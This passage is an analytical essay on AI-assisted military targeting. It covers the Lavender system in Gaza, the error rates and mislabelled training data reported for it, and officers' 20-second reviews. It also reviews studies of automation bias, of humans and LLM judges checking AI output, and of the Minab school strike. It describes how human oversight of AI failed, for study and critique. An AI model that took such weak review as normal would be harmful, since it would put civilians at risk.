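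The definition of an error is also unclear. Abraham writes in one place that the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the 10 per cent counted as errors did not belong to its military wing. The two tests differ because Hamas governed Gaza, and a policeman or a clerk could be affiliated with it without ever fighting. If one in ten of the people who passed the check had only a civilian connection, 19 per cent of the list, or about 7,000 people, would be outside the military wing. One officer asked whether a man counts as an operative if he helps Hamas without a salary, or if he used to belong but has left.

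According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the military then bombed the new holder and his family. A check on whether the named man belonged to Hamas could easily miss this, because the name would be right even though someone else had the phone. If the staff did not examine who was holding each phone, these errors are in addition to the 10 per cent error rate.

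The men the military attacked were not a random sample of the list either. Where's Daddy? found people who slept at home with a working phone. A fighter sleeping in a tunnel would have been harder to find than a clerk listed by mistake. If the wrongly listed 10 per cent were twice as likely as the rest to be found at home, they would make up about 18 per cent of the men attacked.

### Errors in the training data

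*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch had identified the same method from the 2023 lecture. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of two kinds, such as tanks and things that are not tanks. Israel had examples of people it considered members but no comparable list of confirmed non-members. In positive-unlabelled learning, everyone else goes into the training data without a label, including any fighters the agency has not discovered. The software then looks for people who resemble the labelled ones.

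This makes the labels very important. A label error is a wrong answer among the training examples. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender, said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said they included civil defence workers in the training examples, along with data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

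Mislabelling a single group of people in the training data can put many others at risk. Civil defence workers, for example, may be on call at night, turn up wherever a bomb has fallen and ring the same few colleagues from each place. Software trained to treat them as operatives will give high scores to other people with similar habits, such as ambulance drivers, even if none of those people was in the training data. Scattered mistakes do less damage, because a mislabelled baker, teacher and taxi driver would have little in common for the software to learn.

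A check by the same intelligence service may not reveal the problem. If its staff also regarded civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, they would have marked every one on the list as correct. Adding civil defence workers to the training data could therefore raise the measured accuracy while putting more civilians on the list.

Israeli authorities define terrorist groups broadly and have banned Palestinian human rights organisations as such. Human Rights Watch warns that a tool trained on these definitions would reproduce them, though it is not known whether Lavender's developers used them. It also considers positive-unlabelled learning largely guesswork when so many data points are unconfirmed. That seems too sweeping, because the method can produce useful leads if the labels are good and somebody investigates the results. The officers' testimony is most damaging on those two points.

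### Why Gaza differs from Pakistan

SKYNET, the American search for couriers in Pakistan, would have produced a list consisting almost entirely of the wrong people, because couriers were rare. Members of armed groups are far more common in Gaza. An Israeli intelligence database from May 2025 lists about 47,700 active fighters in Hamas and Islamic Jihad, according to Al Jazeera's *Did Israel know over 80 percent of those it killed in Gaza*. That is one resident in 48, or around 8 per cent of adult men, since about half of Gazans are children.

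For both places, the table uses the error rates of SKYNET's first random forest, which missed half of the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of other phones.

| | Pakistan | Gaza |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phones or people searched | 55,000,000 | 2,300,000 |
| Members of the group sought | 1,000 (a guess) | 47,700 |
| Members flagged | 500 | 23,850 |
| Others flagged | 99,000 | 4,050 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 85% |

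The same classifier can go from nearly useless to mostly right when the base rate rises. If 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, as the officers' figures imply, Lavender wrongly flagged about 0.16 per cent of non-members. Base rates therefore give no reason to dismiss the claim that it was 90 per cent accurate.

The comparison is rough because a fighter in Gaza may share a building, a surname and sometimes a phone with relatives who don't fight, so the error rates from Pakistan may not hold there. The figure of 47,700 also comes from Israel. If it includes policemen or men who left Hamas years ago, the true base rate is lower, and so is the precision.

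### Twenty seconds

Once the military had approved the lists, officers did not have to find out why Lavender had selected someone or look at the underlying intelligence. For junior targets, the sources said, they only had to check that the target was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their armed wings, so a woman's name was probably a mistake. B. could usually tell a target's sex from a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians followed.

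This check can catch the software's mistakes only when the person flagged is a woman. The civil defence worker, the brother with a borrowed phone and the man who shares a fighter's name and nickname would all remain flagged.

Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while checking them for five hours each takes 185,000 hours. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If they had done nothing else, the quick check would have taken each of them 41 minutes and the thorough one 77 eight-hour shifts. One officer defended the quick check on these grounds, saying that it was worth taking the time to verify a senior commander, but that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". He accepted that the military would sometimes attack the wrong person.

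B. also defended Lavender on the grounds that everyone in the operations room had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical method far more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. He may well have been right that an angry soldier would choose targets worse than Lavender did. But the people who lowered the threshold and decided how many civilians they would accept killing had also lost people that day, and the software did nothing to reduce the effect of grief and anger on those decisions.

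### The military's reply and the later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its reply to the Guardian, in which it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

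The denial that any system makes predictions is hard to believe. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre had publicly described ranking people by their likeness to militants, and three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender estimates each person's likelihood of membership. The statement about independent examination may accurately describe the rules, but Abraham's sources were describing what officers did. If Lavender's output was never a list of confirmed operatives, it was all the more important for someone to confirm them, yet the reply gives no figures on how long analysts spent on a case or how many nominations they rejected.

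The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and found that practice varied more than B. had described. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction. The military reduced this to one when the war began. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. One person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. "In the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half", said this person, who considered that acceptable in wartime, but "then they sometimes cut all the work".

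*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect", citing the Post's article. That article shows that 20 seconds was not the general rule, but it doesn't support so broad a correction. It independently repeats the most serious claim, that the target's sex was sometimes the only thing anyone checked. Kahn and colleagues also attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. Abraham's officers would probably agree, since they described a deliberate decision to stop checking.

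The Post found some checks that Abraham had not described. Soldiers obtained live photographs of people inside their homes and used face recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches appeared accurate, and the comparison would show if a man was merely carrying a target's phone. But it would not show whether the person in the picture was still an active member, which worried some of the soldiers.

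Other safeguards were weaker than they looked. An internal audit found that some of the software for processing Arabic misinterpreted slang. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander could therefore have mistaken an algorithm's score for an informant's claim.

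Both investigations relied on anonymous sources, and some people may have spoken to both, which would make the two less independent than they seem. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but concludes that Israel used the systems more for speed than for accuracy. There is strong evidence that junior targets were given a very brief check at some stage of the war, but it is not known how many of the 37,000 went through it.

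### The dead

Not everyone on the list died, so 3,700 wrong names would not mean 3,700 wrongful killings of the men named. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that by May 2025 the military believed it had killed about 8,900 fighters by all means, including ground combat. The military regarded 7,330 of these deaths as certain and 1,570 as probable, and most of the fighters were junior. The number of people who died beside the listed men is separate and much larger.

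The figure of 83 per cent comes from subtracting the 8,900 from a total of about 53,000 dead and counting the rest as civilians. Those counted as civilians will include some fighters whom nobody identified. Abraham's sources said the military had stopped checking who had been killed in attacks on junior targets, which would make such omissions more likely. But a source told +972 Magazine that a specific piece of intelligence supports each death the database records as certain, so somebody later confirmed thousands of them. According to Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* (2025), a retired Israeli general said the numbers of dead fighters that Israel announces had "absolutely no connection" with what was happening.

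Even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate, most of the dead would still have been civilians. Two officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the military allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior target. Another gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten other people in it. If the military bombed 100 such houses and killed everyone inside, 1,100 people would die. With a flawless list, 100 of them, or 9 per cent, would be Hamas members. With 90 per cent precision, 90 of them, or 8 per cent, would be.

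The estimates of how many people were at home were crude. According to the Post, one unit divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower by the number of people who normally lived in the district, and the software showed green if the result was 25 per cent or less. This method missed people whose phones had dead batteries and children who had no phones. Even a correct average for a district does not show how many people are in a particular house. After an evacuation, one house may be empty while three families hide in the next. An officer told Abraham that the military had bombed a house without knowing that several families were inside.

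Later reporting has mostly covered the scale of the killing. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) used data from the conflict monitor Acled for the months after Israel resumed its offensive in March 2025. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, notes that Israeli officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000 after long disputing the ministry's counts.

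Ben Daniel argues that the government wanted more destruction than the military's old procedures could deliver, and that AI made it possible. By 10 November 2023 the military had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. But his best anecdote is partly evidence against his argument. When the chief of staff explained two days into the war that he lacked 5,000 approved targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets". A government with that attitude might have bombed heavily without any list. AI made it much easier to justify each bomb with a named man or a numbered building.

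The documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor report that in many cases the target turned out not to have been in the house, and they conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional. Israel says it has gone to great lengths to avoid civilian casualties and accuses Hamas of using civilians as human shields, which Hamas denies. Abraham and Szor had already published some of the film's testimony in the earlier reports, so the film does not independently corroborate everything in them.

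### Changes in use

By April 2024, Abraham's sources said, the military had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for attacks on their homes. They said this was partly because of American pressure and partly because bombing and displacement had ruined the data that linked people to addresses. An officer called E. said that the attacks on junior members lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. E.'s account is hard to reconcile with the other testimony, in which the sweeping approval came after two weeks and tens of thousands of names entered the tracking systems even later.

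Associated Press (2025) found from internal company information that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI services also rose, and in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the 7 October attack. The figure covers commercial AI use in general, so it does not show how much of the increase was for choosing targets.

The methods for finding people at home may also have changed. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* reports that officers in the 2026 film describe a system that took data from thousands of hacked phones. They said that the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, were enough to trigger an airstrike. The military had not responded when the article appeared. A child's greeting is better evidence than a phone signal that a father has come home, but it is not evidence that he is a fighter.

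## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Suppose a program nominates 1,000 people and 100 of them are the wrong people, which is the error rate Israeli staff reported for Lavender. If a reviewer catches 30 of the 100 and never rejects a correct nomination, the reviewer approves 970 people, 70 of them wrongly. The review has cut the share of errors from 10 per cent to 7.2 per cent.

A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of a machine's mistakes does about as well as doctors did in one experiment. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI models that check clinical notes, cites the experiment, in which Biro and colleagues had doctors review AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

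Reviewers also reject some correct nominations. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts spotted 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. At those rates, a reviewer of the 1,000 nominations would reject 44 wrong ones and 90 right ones. Of the 866 approved, 56 (6.5 per cent) would be wrong.

A reviewer who rejected 30 per cent of the list at random would also catch about 30 errors, but would throw out 270 correct nominations. Of the nominations approved, 10 per cent would still be wrong. Fewer of the wrong people would die, but a commander could achieve the same result by shortening the list. To make the list more accurate, a reviewer has to reject wrong nominations at a higher rate than right ones.

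### Time and information

More time helps only if the target's folder contains evidence of the error. The table assumes, for illustration, that when it does, each minute of reading gives the reviewer a one-in-ten chance of finding the error. One column assumes that such evidence exists for all 100 errors, and the other that it exists for only 40, because in the remaining 60 cases every record is accurate and the mistake lies elsewhere, as when a man has lent his phone to his brother.

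| Time per nomination | Hours for all 1,000 | Errors left if the folder could expose 100 | Errors left if it could expose 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 97 | 99 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 59 | 84 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 4 | 62 |

With an uninformative folder, no amount of reading can reduce the number of errors below 60, but new information can. If a live photograph of whoever was holding the phone exposed half of those 60 errors, half an hour of reading plus the photograph would leave about 32.

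*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how an AI reviewer's catch rate rose with the number of look-ups it was allowed. The researchers planted a wrong figure in drafts about company accounts and let the model look up lines in the original statements. The model caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The first look-up raised the catch rate about four times as much as each later one did on average, partly because the model was good at guessing which line to check. The study used only 25 faulty drafts at each level, and the model could consult an original statement that contained the right answer, which intelligence officers can rarely do.

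### Friend or enemy?

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject advice that is more reliable than the alternative.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) looked for both in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by features such as its wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then identified ten more. In most of these ten rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively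 tested or still in training.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted about half of their first answers, so people probably followed it in nearly half of the disagreements.

How often participants switched their answers after an algorithm's advice varied with their background in AI. The predicted rate was 20 per cent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. But a high rate of switching does not necessarily show automation bias, because half of the advice was correct, and participants who had misidentified the aircraft were right to follow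 correct advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the comparison group. The paper gives two sets of rates without reconciling them, but the ratio is similar in both. The text reports 6.5 per cent for the cadets and 11.6 per cent for the comparison group, while the summary tables report 14 and 23 per cent.

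The cadets were also less likely than the public to follow an algorithm's wrong advice. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to answer correctly, they switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. When only the trials in which the algorithm was wrong are counted, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

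Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful because the paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who was already right, and whose algorithm agreed, had nothing to change but would count as having rejected the advice. The paper's 516 cadet trials seem to include such rounds, since 516 is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received an algorithm's advice at all (236 cadets, five rounds each, an algorithm in 44 per cent of them, makes 519).

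The same problem affects the rates for following wrong advice, which would be higher if they covered only people who were right before they saw the advice. The cadets would probably still have an advantage over the public, since they were better at the task and so were right more often to begin with.

The source of the advantage is less clear, and the paper says it cannot prove that military education was the cause. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became far more familiar in between. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The public's score was barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice, though the paper adjusts for this in its comparison of errors. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and none was an experienced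 targeting officer. The study also did not test for errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine never flagged it.

The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they had described it as still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but the "tested" advisers in this experiment were wrong just as often as the others. An officer who is told that a program is 90 per cent accurate likewise depends on whoever tested it.

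### A robot that advised at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the stakes of a simulated drone mission feel real by first showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants then saw eight aerial photographs, one at a time, for about two-thirds of a second each. Every photograph had a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol, then heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and chose whether to fire a missile.

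The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their answers 58.3 per cent of the time, and the 423 people in a second, online experiment did so 67.3 per cent of the time. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent in their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41.3 per cent.

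People deferred to a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box almost as often as to an expressive humanoid robot. They were somewhat more reluctant to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so advice to kill influenced them less than advice to hold fire.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The robot's advice was random and deserved no trust, but the participants had no way to discover that. Suppose a student who was right 72 per cent of the time believed the robot was right 80 per cent of the time. If that belief were true, the robot would be right in 61 per cent of their disagreements, so the student would do better to change the answer. A robot that accurate would disagree with the student in four or five rounds out of 12. The random robot disagreed in six, and nobody would notice the difference without feedback.

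The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people do when they cannot check a machine than of how they treat one they know to be unreliable. It is still relevant to targeting, where officers often don't learn whether earlier nominations were right. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures, and want someone to repeat the experiment with military personnel.

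### Do professionals do better?

Experts may well be harder to mislead when they work in their own field. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave unfamiliar problems, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias gave experts realistic tasks from their own field. Three other studies with such experts found much weaker evidence of bias.

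The studies are very different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that knowledge and motivation matter. An experienced intelligence officer resembles the experts in these studies, but becomes more like a hurried online worker when there are dozens of names to clear before the end of a shift.

Even experts working in their own fields miss a lot, though. In the studies of doctors and reviewers of teaching videos, both groups missed more than half of the planted errors. This may not be automation bias, since they might have missed just as many in a colleague's work, but the errors get through either way. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 55 per cent of the ratings that were off by four points and only 29 per cent of those off by two. Mistakes in targeting can be equally hard to spot when the wrong man is a plausible target, such as a militia leader's cousin.

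### Why a good system gets less checking

Accurate advice can make people worse at catching a machine's remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

An officer who reviews 50 nominations a day will see five errors a day if one in ten is wrong, but only about one a month if one in a thousand is wrong. Most people who read carefully for weeks without finding an error will start to read less carefully.

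The officer's doubts are also less reliable when the machine's errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a reviewer with the same error rates as the video experts would object to about four of those and to 99 correct ones. Some 96 per cent of the objections would be mistaken, for the same reason that most of the phones SKYNET flagged belonged to the wrong people, and colleagues would soon learn to ignore the objections.

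Less careful review need not cause more deaths if the program makes fewer errors. If 100 nominations are wrong and the reviewer catches 60, 40 errors get through. If a better program makes only 10 errors and the reviewer, now less careful, catches only one, nine get through. The danger is that the program will get worse without anyone noticing. If bombing scatters the population and the number of errors rises to 200, a reviewer who still catches only one in ten will approve 180.

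### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement.

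According to the US Navy's inquiry, the ship's system recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending aircraft with a military code. Some of the crew may therefore have misread the system or not looked at it, rather than distrusted it. Evidence that a system is reliable may persuade a crew that distrusts it, but a crew that misreads numbers under stress needs a clearer display or someone whose job is to reread the numbers.

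In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft as enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse.

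A standing order to believe the machine might have saved the airliner but not the three airmen, and an order to trust the crew's judgement over the machine's would not have saved the airliner. In both cases people needed a quick way to find out which was right, and they had very little time because they thought they were about to be attacked. A man asleep at home poses no such immediate threat, so officers reviewing his nomination as a target can usually take longer, if their superiors let them.

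### Sources and provenance

The table above is a strong argument for giving reviewers a source that the program did not use. Before the war, Israel did this by requiring two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. But none of the experiments on aircraft or drones gave participants a second source, so they don't measure how many more errors targeting officers would catch with one. The argument rests on probability theory and on cases such as Takhar, where any local official could have told the Americans that they had mistaken two men for one.

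Reviewers also need to see where a claim came from and what has happened to it since. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN's four anonymous sources said that an analyst had misidentified the cargo in an AI-assisted report.

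Military planes were already in the air when somebody discovered the mistake. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, says the case appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but Keating acknowledges that nobody has reported exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

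*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. With a long display of every step, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

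Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations of a system's output made people more likely to misplace their trust when the explanations were too simple or too demanding. The most effective designs pushed people to check the output independently. A list of sources is therefore most useful if the reviewer can open the sources and is required to.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only when they ask. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but they are only a proposal for decisions to kill. Deliberating first may not be enough, because participants in the aircraft and drone experiments had already committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and many still changed their answers.

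### Testing the reviewers

An armed force could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by seeding the list with nominations it knows are wrong. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. The studies of doctors and teaching videos also used planted errors to measure how much reviewers catch, but they did not test whether using them routinely in targeting would keep officers alert.

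A force that tests reviewers by planting false nominations would need to plant many of them to measure the detection rate precisely. If a reviewer caught 6 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 12 to 54 per cent. With 60 out of 200, the range would be about 24 to 37 per cent. The planted errors would also have to resemble real mistakes. If every one was a woman's name, an officer who checked only the target's sex would catch them all. The testers would also need a reliable way to withdraw the false nominations before anyone acted on them.

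Rejection rates are easier to collect, because the approvals already leave a record. A low rate limits the share of errors that reviewers can be catching. If 10 per cent of nominations are wrong and officers reject 1 per cent, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors. But a higher rate doesn't prove that they are catching many. If officers reject 30 of 1,000 nominations, they might have caught 30 errors, or three errors and 27 correctly identified fighters, which is about what random rejection would produce. To tell the difference, somebody has to investigate a sample of the rejections and approvals with better evidence than the reviewer had.

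Written reasons would make such an audit much easier, because another officer can check a claim like "seen on camera with a weapon on Tuesday" but can't check a tick in a box. Writing reasons might also slow reviewers down enough to notice a gap, or they might learn to paste in the same sentence every time. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommends that states develop common good practices on testing, auditing, reporting and review after an attack, but this recommendation is not a trial of what works.

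### Could another program do the reviewing?

Software does not get tired, and *Counting the Bandages* found that it can catch every planted error if it has a reliable original to check against and enough look-ups. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI models were worse at noticing what a clinical note left out than at verifying what it contained. None of the five kinds of remedy tested, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, made the models usable for detecting omissions in a single note. The doctors in Biro's experiment also missed many omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors.

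Omissions are a serious problem in targeting. A program that compared the Kabul strike cell's notes with its video might have found nothing wrong, because the cell apparently didn't know that one of the car's stops was an aid group's office.

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that human reviewers contribute something software cannot. In their example, a program flags somebody as a threat, and a human who looks at the video sees that the person is unarmed. They argue that this kind of practical judgement does not reduce to rules, and that if it did, engineers could and probably would have programmed it already. That last step is weak, because systems that learn from examples already do many things that nobody can write down as rules. The example is also easy, because the video shows whether the person is armed.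 A reviewer who has only call records may have too little information to catch a mistake, even with excellent judgement.

### Authority and time to refuse

A reviewer who spots an error still has to be able to stop the attack. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system signalled an American missile launch. He correctly believed the alarm was false. He later explained that an attack with only a handful of missiles made no sense to him. He was using knowledge of how wars start that was not built into the system, and his position allowed him to act on it.

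In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions.

ARI has also proposed a default delay of at least five seconds before lethal decisions about people or platforms such as vehicles. Commanders could waive it for operational need, and it would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets. Five seconds might stop someone from approving a target by reflex, but it is too short for any of the checks that would have helped in Takhar or Kabul. The officers who reviewed Lavender's nominations in 20 seconds took four times the proposed minimum. Requiring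 a minimum number of checks, such as consulting one source that the program did not use, would probably help more than requiring a delay.

### Who takes the blame

Some critics argue that a nominal reviewer mainly serves to absorb blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Commanders might demand so many targets a day that a junior officer clicks "approve" without time to examine them. If a strike then kills the wrong family, investigators may ask why that officer missed the mistake, and the people who set the quota can say that a human approved it.

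Wood and Rebera value human involvement partly because people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility. But they acknowledge that a person in the loop may not understand the system, be able to monitor every step or be quick enough to intervene. It seems unfair to hold officers fully responsible for missing errors they had no means of catching.

Attributing mistakes to automation bias can also wrongly blame the reviewer's judgement. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision higher up the organisation. The Lavender officers who checked only that a target was male said they were doing the check their superiors had asked for. Training them to be more sceptical would have changed little while that instruction was in place.

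Personal responsibility can improve a review, since an officer who expects to answer for a wrongful death has a good reason to examine the evidence. But the officer must be able to refuse a target without being punished. An outsider could judge this from how often officers refused, how often superiors overruled them, and what happened to them afterwards.

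## Why did the checks fail before the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile, and probably two or more, hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, at about 10:45 a.m. The bombing had begun an hour earlier, and school staff had been calling parents to collect their children. Unlike the officers who reviewed Lavender's nominations, who had seconds to notice a mistake, the US military had about ten years to notice that the school's building was no longer part of a naval base.

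The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its report. Satellite photographs show the building's history, but nearly everything known about the military's records and checks comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

The number of dead is also uncertain. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports an early figure from the Iranian authorities, which Amnesty could not corroborate without access to the country. Iranian state media gave higher figures, which appear in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, and in Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) and *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War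 Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) each give a later, lower count.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | 168 | at least 110 | Amnesty International |
| Iranian state media | at least 175 | "many" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Crust News |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 | Shalev |

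The number 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children, so somebody may have mistaken one for the other. The prosecutor's count, which is the most detailed, lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.

### From headquarters to school

The school stands beside a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). A representative of Iranian teachers' unions told Amnesty International that the building had once been the compound's command headquarters. A satellite photograph from October 2013 shows the building inside the compound's perimeter, with guard posts along the walls. By October 2016, new walls separated it from the base, it had its own gates, and two guard posts were gone. Images from 2017 and 2018 show painted grounds and walls like those of other schools in the area. In an image from December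 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard, according to CNN's first report on the inquiry, reprinted by KSL as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

Nobody has established when lessons began at the school. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reports that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, when it was still inside the base. Satellite images can show a new wall, though they may not show when a headquarters becomes a school.

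Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that US military intelligence had gone on classifying the school site as an IRGC facility for years, according to a Russian-language summary by Калинин (2026), *Удар США по школе в Иране*. One Washington Post source said that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong building or officials had thought the school was the depot.

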